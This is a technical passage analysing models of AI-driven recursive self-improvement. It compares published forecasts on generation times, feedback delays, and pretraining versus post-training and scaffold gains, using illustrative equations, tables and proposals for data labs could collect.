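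The same formula gives about six weeks if software doubles every month, as in Davidson's spreadsheet. A lab that expected such rapid progress would have good reason to avoid a 100-day run, so the column for a 30-day first run is more realistic unless the acceleration surprised the lab. The calculation assumes that progress is smooth and that a lab can restart often without losing much time to crashes and preparation.

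Davidson says the version without retraining suits better prompts, better tool use, agent scaffolds and cheaper inference, and perhaps fine-tuning. The 5-month figure therefore applies if these kinds of gains alone drive the explosion, and the 16-month figure applies if every gain requires retraining. Davidson did not model a mixture of the two.

### Generation time and vertical asymptotes

In both versions of the spreadsheet, software has a vertical asymptote, meaning that it grows without limit as a particular date approaches. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) argues that such growth is harder to achieve than most models imply, because the time for one full turn of the feedback loop (the generation time) would have to approach zero.

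Many models use the equation Ȧ = kA^r, which produces a vertical asymptote whenever r is greater than 1. It treats improvement as continuous, but a real loop turns in steps. Ord writes the stepwise version as

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

where A(n) is capability after n turns and f gives the improvement from each turn. Only a finite number of turns can happen before any given date if each takes at least some minimum time, and each adds a finite amount. Capability therefore stays finite, however fast f grows. If f(A) = A², for example, the continuous equation has a vertical asymptote, while the stepwise one gives doubly exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially.

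A vertical asymptote requires infinitely many turns before some date. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that AI researchers kept doubling the speed of the computers they ran on. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so all the doublings fit into four years. But if successive turns take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total grows without limit, and there is no asymptote.

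Ord proves that a vertical asymptote occurs only when the generation times add up to a finite total and capability, A, grows without bound. The size of each improvement makes little difference. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, multiplying A by 2^A each time doesn't produce an asymptote, but if it takes 1/n^1.01 years, adding 1/n to A each time does.

This delay affects how to interpret Davidson's 16-month figure. The spreadsheet can reach infinity with retraining only because it trains the AI continuously and each day's additions improve the AI immediately. A lab that had to spend at least a month training each new model from scratch would never reach infinity, though its AI might still become extremely capable within 16 months.

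Ord thinks generation time very probably has a minimum. If each generation raises capability by a constant percentage, growth speeds up as generations get shorter, then settles into a faster exponential once they reach the minimum. Growth eventually slows as capability approaches some limit. These limits don't make rapid progress safe, since research at a steady ten times the human pace would still fit a decade of progress into a year. Ord suggests that governments could require labs to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

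### The steps that remain without pretraining

In Ord's examples, a feedback loop takes decades for new chip-making technology, months for better pretraining and seconds for redesigning a scaffold. A loop that skips pretraining can run much faster, but a person or an AI still has to think of a change, test whether it helps and put it into use.

Testing a change can take longer than making it. An AI can rewrite a scaffold in minutes, but it then has to try the new version on enough tasks to tell an improvement from luck. The Darwin Gödel Machine took roughly four hours for each round of rewriting and testing its scaffold. Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning runs took 36 hours, and evaluating the results and choosing among them took another 12. If training became ten times faster and evaluation did not, evaluation would take about three-quarters of the total time.

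Reinforcement learning may also have to wait for suitable tasks. Olmo 3.1 took only 21 extra days partly because the tasks and training software already existed.

Safety testing can also set a minimum delay. If a lab spends two weeks testing each version before using it for research, the loop can run at most 26 times a year, no matter how quickly the AI finds improvements. Testing only after several small changes would allow more runs, but each change would go into use with less scrutiny.

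The generation time without pretraining is therefore probably hours or days for scaffolds and weeks for reinforcement learning. Ord also expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly if the rest of the system stays the same, because a scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research.

### A delay in the equations

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the rate of AI progress as depending partly on how capable AI was τ years earlier, where τ is the delay before a more capable AI makes research more productive.

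The model's central quantity, R, compares how much an advance helps later research with how much harder it makes the next advance to find. A small lead in capability grows over successive development cycles if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1. The delay does not change this threshold, just as it does not change the condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

The delay, τ, limits how fast the lead can grow. More researchers and chips can raise the lead's growth rate, but only towards a limit of ln(R)/τ. If R is 1.5 and τ is half a year, the limit is about 0.81 a year, and the lead takes at least ten months to double. With the same R and a delay of about a week, it could double in under two weeks.

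Burtsev did not measure the delay, but uses half a year as the standard value because it seems plausible. Even with that delay, capability in the most extreme scenario rises from a level labelled artificial general intelligence to one labelled superintelligence in 0.45 years. Because this is shorter than the delay, all the AI help with research during that period comes from systems below the first level. The two levels are arbitrary points on the model's scale, so the scenario is not a forecast.

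### Illustration: mixing short and long delays

Burtsev's basic model has one delay at any given time, while a real lab benefits from scaffolds within days and from new pretraining methods after months. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the two combine. Let s be the share of gains that reach research after 0.02 years, or about a week, and let the rest take half a year:

Ȧ(t) = 2 × [s × A(t − 0.02) + (1 − s) × A(t − 0.5)]

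Here A(t − 0.5) is the value of A half a year before time t. The 2 means that A would grow at a rate of 2 a year, or about 7.4-fold, if there were no delays. To find the steady growth rate g, substitute A = e^(gt) and divide both sides by e^(gt):

g = 2 × [s × e^(−0.02g) + (1 − s) × e^(−0.5g)]

| Share with the short delay (s) | Growth rate (g) | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
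| 0 | 1.13 | 3.1-fold | 7.3 months |
| 0.5 | 1.45 | 4.3-fold | 5.7 months |
| 1 | 1.92 | 6.9-fold | 4.3 months |

Giving all the gains the long delay instead of the short one lowers the growth rate by 0.79. Moving half of them to the short delay recovers 0.32 of that, or about 40 percent. Moving the other half recovers more, the remaining 60 percent, because a six-month delay has a larger effect when growth is faster. At a growth rate of 1.13, A was 57 percent of its current value six months ago, but at 1.92 it was 38 percent.

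Shortening the long delay can help almost as much. If all the gains went through pretraining but took three months instead of six, the growth rate would be 1.41, which recovers about 35 percent of the loss. A lab could therefore speed up the loop considerably by training models more often, without finding more ways to bypass pretraining.

The short route matters more when research is faster. With 20 in place of 2, the growth rate is 3.5 if all gains have the long delay, 8.6 if half do and 14.9 if none do. In the middle case, A was about 1.4 percent of its current value six months ago, so the slow gains add almost nothing and nearly all growth comes from the fast gains, which the equation assumes will never run out.

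## Representing these gains in a two-stage model

The calculation with short and long delays still added every gain to one quantity, A. Most published models of AI progress do the same, and differ mainly in how they include gains from post-training, scaffolds and inference compute in that quantity.

### One multiplier for all software

Davidson's 2023 takeoff model and Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which simulates the effects of AI automation on the world economy, both represent software quality with a single number. In *GATE*, that number applies to all existing chips at once, whether they are training models or running them, so a better optimizer and a better scaffold have the same effect.

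*GATE* also limits how much software can improve. As the remaining distance to this ceiling shrinks on a logarithmic scale, software's growth rate falls in proportion. If software could improve a millionfold in total, the ceiling alone would halve its growth rate by the time it had improved a thousandfold. The ceiling applies to all software together, so in the model, scaffolds can't run out of improvements before pretraining does.

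Epoch AI lists the use of a single dimension among the model's limitations. The same number rises whether a technique reduces the compute needed for familiar tasks or an architecture makes new tasks possible. Epoch AI did not model these two kinds of progress separately because it thought too little was known about how they relate.

The AI Futures Model, a forecasting model released in December 2025, includes post-training gains but does not identify them separately. It estimates effective compute from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. METR tests finished models inside scaffolds, so a scaffold that lets a model complete longer tasks raises the estimate even without any further training.

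This works well enough for forecasting task length, because the measurement includes whatever made longer tasks possible. It works less well for the feedback loop. In the AI Futures Model, effective compute determines both how much coding AI can automate and how good its "research taste" is, meaning its judgment about which experiments to run and what to learn from them. If a scaffold helped only with coding, the model would still treat it as improving research taste.

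### Narrow capability and growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues partly avoid this problem by separating narrow from broad capability, since only narrow capability enters their condition for acceleration in A. For broad capability (C₂) to accelerate too, the total elasticity in that condition plus the percentage change in ε(C₂, A) per 1 percent rise in A must be above 1. Suppose the total elasticity is 1.1, but each 1 percent rise in A reduces ε(C₂, A) by 0.3 percent. The sum is then 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8, so the growth of broad capability slows even as algorithms improve faster and faster.

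Reinforcement learning could produce this pattern, since it helps most with tasks that a program can check. Ord points out that even with unlimited effective compute, current methods might not succeed at tasks whose results nobody can score cleanly. Measured efficiency could then rise without limit while AI remained worse than people at some kinds of work.

Feedback can also be strong in one part of AI development and absent from the rest. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause temporary accelerations, or "growth spurts". Suppose a training run spends 50 units of compute on each of two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, a 1.8-fold gain in overall efficiency. Even infinite efficiency in that process would only double overall efficiency. At first, a 1 percent improvement in the process raises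 overall efficiency by 0.5 percent, but after the tenfold improvement, a further 1 percent adds only 0.09 percent.

A low ceiling has the same effect. If software uses chips at half their theoretical speed, AI can make it at most twice as fast.

The paper suggests that AI will help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making inference faster or getting better performance from an existing model, and less with new architectures. If so, the first periods of rapid growth will probably come from gains that need no new pretraining run.

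### The 15 percent threshold

To estimate how strong the loop is now, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite their condition as a product of three terms:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research inputs. The paper assumes that both triple each year, so the return is 1. It estimates the effect of algorithms on capability from the relationship between training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which ten times the compute adds about 15 points. If capability is defined as the exponential of the index, the elasticity is about 6.5. The product is therefore above 1 if each additional point on the index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

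The paper's estimate of the actual effect is about 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not established that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold increase in productivity from using Claude. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that increase is a factor of 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09 per point.

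Even 9 percent is probably too high for the period as a whole. The fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, according to the paper, and research effort rises by less than people's productivity does, because research also needs compute. But the effect has probably been growing, so an average since early 2025 may understate its current size.

The return to research is just as doubtful. The paper's threefold growth in A comes from a study of pretraining, but the capability index measures finished models, including the effects of post-training. If Ho's tenfold estimate for all training were used instead, with the same productivity data and growth in research inputs, the return would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent. The estimated 9 percent would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI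 reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Capability and efficiency as separate requirements

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to a different simplification. Standard models treat research labor as one quantity, so enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one. That implies, implausibly in Tadepalli's view, that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

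In the alternative model, research consists of many tasks, all of them necessary. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much AI gets done per unit of inference compute on those tasks. The paper uses "effective compute" for efficiency multiplied by the chips available to run AI researchers. This measures research labor supplied at inference, so it isn't comparable with A × T.

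Neither kind of progress can make up for a lack of the other. Under the paper's main assumption about how easily tasks substitute for one another, if AI could do half of the tasks, unlimited AI labor would raise research output only about 5.9-fold, because people would still have to do the rest. If AI could do 90 percent, the limit would be about 370-fold. If AI became able to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips would have to cover more work.

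Progress accelerates in the long run only if both of these ratios exceed 1:

efficiency returns = g_E / g_R

capability returns = g_H / ((1 − σ) × g_R)

Here g_R is the growth rate of research inputs, g_E is the growth rate of efficiency, and g_H is the rate of decline in the share of tasks that only people can do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0 if no task can substitute for another and 0.61 in the main calibration.

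Tadepalli estimates capability returns of 3.45 from the length of tasks that AI can complete, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software and assumes that each doubling of task length automates about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work. Efficiency returns are only 1.07, because efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research inputs about 2.4-fold.

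Both central estimates are above 1, but their 95 percent intervals run from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the ranges only span the published evidence. The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more robust, because efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80 percent of draws.

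Post-training gains can count as progress in either capability or efficiency. A scaffold raises capability if it lets AI do a new research task, and efficiency if it improves work on a task that AI could already do. The figure for efficiency growth pools four estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten, and three of them are for training, although the model uses inference efficiency. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, more than learning all the other inputs combined.

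### Illustration: a second stock of improvements

Cunningham and colleagues add a second stock for inference efficiency in an appendix, but none of these models has a separate stock for post-training and scaffolds. The following extension adds one. It is an illustration with invented numbers:

C = (A × T)^a × S^b

S is the stock of post-training and scaffold improvements, which raise capability without a new pretraining run. The exponents a and b determine how strongly capability responds to each part. Training compute, human labor and the chips used for research stay fixed.

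Let Q be the amount of research that people and AI do per unit of time. A fixed share goes to improving A and the rest to improving S. More capable AI raises Q, and because T is fixed, Q is proportional to A^u × S^v. The exponent u is the strength of the loop through A and equals a times the elasticity of research with respect to capability. Similarly, v equals b times that elasticity.

Each stock follows its own Jones law of motion, with its own difficulty parameter:

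Ȧ = Q × A^(1−β_A)

Ṡ = Q × S^(1−β_S)

The equations leave out constants, including the shares of research, because these affect the speed of progress but not whether it accelerates.

The condition for acceleration follows in three steps:

1. Let W be the total research done so far, so that Ẇ = Q. Dividing the equation for A by A^(1−β_A) and adding up over time shows that A^(β_A) eventually grows in proportion to W. A is therefore proportional to W^(1/β_A), and S to W^(1/β_S).
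2. Substituting these into Q gives Ẇ ∝ W^(u/β_A + v/β_S).
3. The growth rate of W is Ẇ/W, which rises with W only if the exponent is above 1.

Since A and S are powers of W, they accelerate under the same condition:

u/β_A + v/β_S > 1

The general method that Cunningham and colleagues use for models with several stocks gives the same result.

Suppose both difficulty parameters are 1, u is 0.6 and v is 0.5. If only A improves, each doubling of A raises the amount of research 1.52-fold (2^0.6), but the next doubling takes twice as much research, so the growth rate falls by 24 percent. If only S improves, each doubling of S lowers the growth rate by 29 percent. If both double, research rises 2.14-fold (2^1.1), which more than offsets the doubled difficulty, so the growth rate rises by 7 percent.

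The pretraining and post-training loops each fade on their own, but together they accelerate. A forecaster who studied them separately would find both below the threshold for acceleration and could wrongly rule it out.

### When post-training reaches a ceiling

The result changes if S can no longer grow. In the table, both stocks start at 1, and A initially grows at a rate that would double it in a year. The entries show how many months each doubling of A takes.

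| Doubling of A | S never improves | S improves until it reaches 16 | S keeps improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 13.8 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| 2nd | 18.2 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| 4th | 31.8 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| 5th | 41.9 | 10.5 | 8.8 |
| 6th | 55.3 | 13.8 | 8.2 |
| 8th | 96.3 | 24.1 | 7.1 |

For the first four doublings, the last two columns are identical. An observer would see more than three years of steady acceleration, with no sign in the growth rates that it was about to end. Once S reaches 16, only the loop through A remains, and its strength of 0.6 is too low to sustain the acceleration. Capability slows down before A does. Its growth rate drops by 45 percent as soon as S stops improving, because S had been contributing five-elevenths of the growth.

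A real ceiling would probably slow S gradually, as the software ceiling does in *GATE*. Some limit seems likely for any one base model, as Ord argues for scaffolds.

A better base model could raise the ceiling, however. On difficult tasks, stronger models sometimes gain more from a good scaffold, and reinforcement learning works better after more pretraining. Suppose the highest possible S is proportional to A^θ. Once S reaches this moving ceiling, the two stocks rise together, and acceleration requires

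u + θ × v > β_A

With the same numbers, θ has to be above 0.8, so each doubling of A would have to raise the ceiling on S by more than 74 percent. Existing studies suggest that θ is above zero for some tasks, but nobody has estimated its value.

Adding the two loops also depends on the capability formula multiplying A and S, which lets progress in one compensate for slow progress in the other. If capability instead depended on whichever was worse, as research output eventually does in Tadepalli's model, the pace of progress would depend on the smaller of u/β_A and v/β_S. The smaller value here is 0.5, so progress would slow down. Scaffolds can make up for some of a model's weaknesses but not all, so the real relationship is probably between these two cases.

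### Reinforcement learning, absorption and delays

Reinforcement learning can have its own compute budget, R, separate from pretraining compute, P:

C = (A × P)^a × R^c × S^b

Suppose a is 0.6, c is 0.2, and a lab has been spending 1 percent of its training compute on reinforcement learning. The best share under this formula is c/(a + c), or 25 percent. Moving to that share cuts pretraining compute by about a quarter and raises reinforcement learning compute 25-fold, which increases capability by 61 percent without any research or additional chips. But the lab can make this switch only once, so a forecaster who mistook the gain for a trend would predict too much progress. If returns to reinforcement learning level off, as the sigmoid law implies, the formula also overstates the gain from large increases in R.

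S can also fall when a new model learns to do what the scaffold did for the old one. With a at 0.6 and b at 0.5, suppose this lowers S from 8 to 2. For the new model to be exactly as capable as the old model was with its scaffold, A has to rise by a factor of 3.2. A forecaster who recorded the increase in A but left S at 8 would overestimate capability twofold.

Absorption may also extend progress. If the ceiling of 16 applies to what post-training and scaffolds can add to any one model, a fall from 8 to 2 leaves room for three more doublings instead of one. Each new model would then start another round of quick improvements, if people can find new techniques that it lacks.

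Different delays for A and S would not change the threshold, but they could mislead forecasters. Early data on a research speedup would come mostly from S, which responds faster than A and is more likely to be near a ceiling.

### Counting inference compute once

Extra inference can make an AI researcher more capable, but it also means a lab can run fewer of them on the same chips. Suppose a lab's chips can run 10,000 AI researchers at ordinary settings. If better performance takes 100 times as much inference compute per task, the same chips can run only 100 researchers at the higher setting.

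A forecaster could easily assume that the lab has 10,000 of the better researchers by estimating C from benchmark scores achieved with large token budgets, but the number of researchers from the compute needed to run a model with a small token budget. The forecast then assumes 100 times as many chips as the lab has.

*GATE* avoids this error by counting the extra inference compute each task needs. In the paper's example, a model trained with 10³⁰ effective FLOP can use up to 100 times the usual inference compute to do tasks that would otherwise need a model trained with up to 10³¹. A task at that limit requires the full 100 times, and one that would otherwise need a model trained with about 3 × 10³⁰ requires 10 times. Tasks within the model's ordinary ability require no extra inference, and no amount of inference is enough for tasks beyond the limit.

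In the appendix by Cunningham and colleagues, gains in inference efficiency create a second feedback loop, which adds to the main one and so could push the total above the threshold. The paper cites a METR test as evidence that this second loop is currently weak. In the test, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human labor diminished much more slowly.

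### The case for a single stock

The simple model is better than its list of omissions suggests. Define a combined software stock

B = A × S^(b/a)

Capability is then (B × T)^a, the usual function of effective compute. If A and S both keep improving and research stays divided in the same way, B eventually follows a Jones law with a difficulty parameter of its own:

1/β_B = 1/β_A + (b/a)/β_S

In the illustration, β_B is 0.545 and u/β_B is 1.1, which equals the sum of the two loops. A forecaster with accurate data on total software progress would therefore reach the right conclusion even without being able to tell A from S.

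The two-stock model needs two exponents, two difficulty parameters and a parameter for the effect of capability on research. Adding a moving ceiling, absorption and two delays brings the total to about ten numbers, most of which nobody has measured. With so many unmeasured parameters, a forecaster could match almost any history and still predict either acceleration or stagnation, whereas the simple model's mistakes are easy to find.

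However, B has to include everything that S includes, and estimates based on pretraining alone don't. Correcting that mismatch would probably improve forecasts more than adding a second stock.

A model with a single stock can't predict the effect of a change to only one part of software progress. If governments froze progress in pretraining, for example, the loop through S would have a strength of 0.5 in the illustration, and progress would slow down. The single-stock model also can't distinguish a lasting acceleration from one that ends when scaffolds can't be improved further. For most forecasts, a sensible compromise is to keep the single stock and check how much the results change if part of recent software progress stops.

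### Data that would separate the two stocks

A lab could test whether these gains multiply by combining an old and a new base model with old and new post-training and scaffolds, then testing all four systems with the same inference budget. Suppose the old combination scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the new base model alone adds 6 points, and the new post-training and scaffold alone add 5. If the gains multiply, the new combination should score 161, since multiplying capability means adding points on the index. A score near 156 would suggest that the new base model already includes the gains from the new post-training and scaffold. A score well above 161 would suggest that better base models make post-training and scaffolds more valuable.

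The comparison wouldn't be perfect, because settings chosen for one base model may not suit another. It also wouldn't reveal how hard further improvements are to find. Other parts of the model need different data:

| Unknown | Data that would help |
|---|---|
| How quickly each stock gets harder to improve | Several years of research spending on pretraining and post-training, with separate measures of progress |
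| The strength of each loop | Trials that give similar research teams AI systems of different capability |
| The ceiling on S | Repeated attempts to improve the same base model over several years |
| Returns to reinforcement learning | Compute and numbers of tasks used for each model |
| The delays | Dates when a lab found each improvement and first used it in research |
| The cost of AI researchers | Scores at several token budgets and the compute used to run models for research |

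Labs already have some of these figures. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish their spending on each research input, because outsiders have almost no data on how much goes to inference. To learn how much research depends on compute, they suggest randomly assigning different amounts of labor and experimental compute to research teams. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

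Even complete data would describe the loops only over the range a lab had observed. Ord shows that returns over a finite period can't establish whether growth would become infinite, since that depends on what happens at higher levels of capability. Regular measurements could still show whether the loops were getting stronger and whether S was approaching its limit.

Anthropic has begun to collect something similar. According to Tadepalli, the company has divided its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one. It has published only the totals. Ratings for each task before and after a new scaffold, and again after a new base model, would show which kinds of research each change automates.
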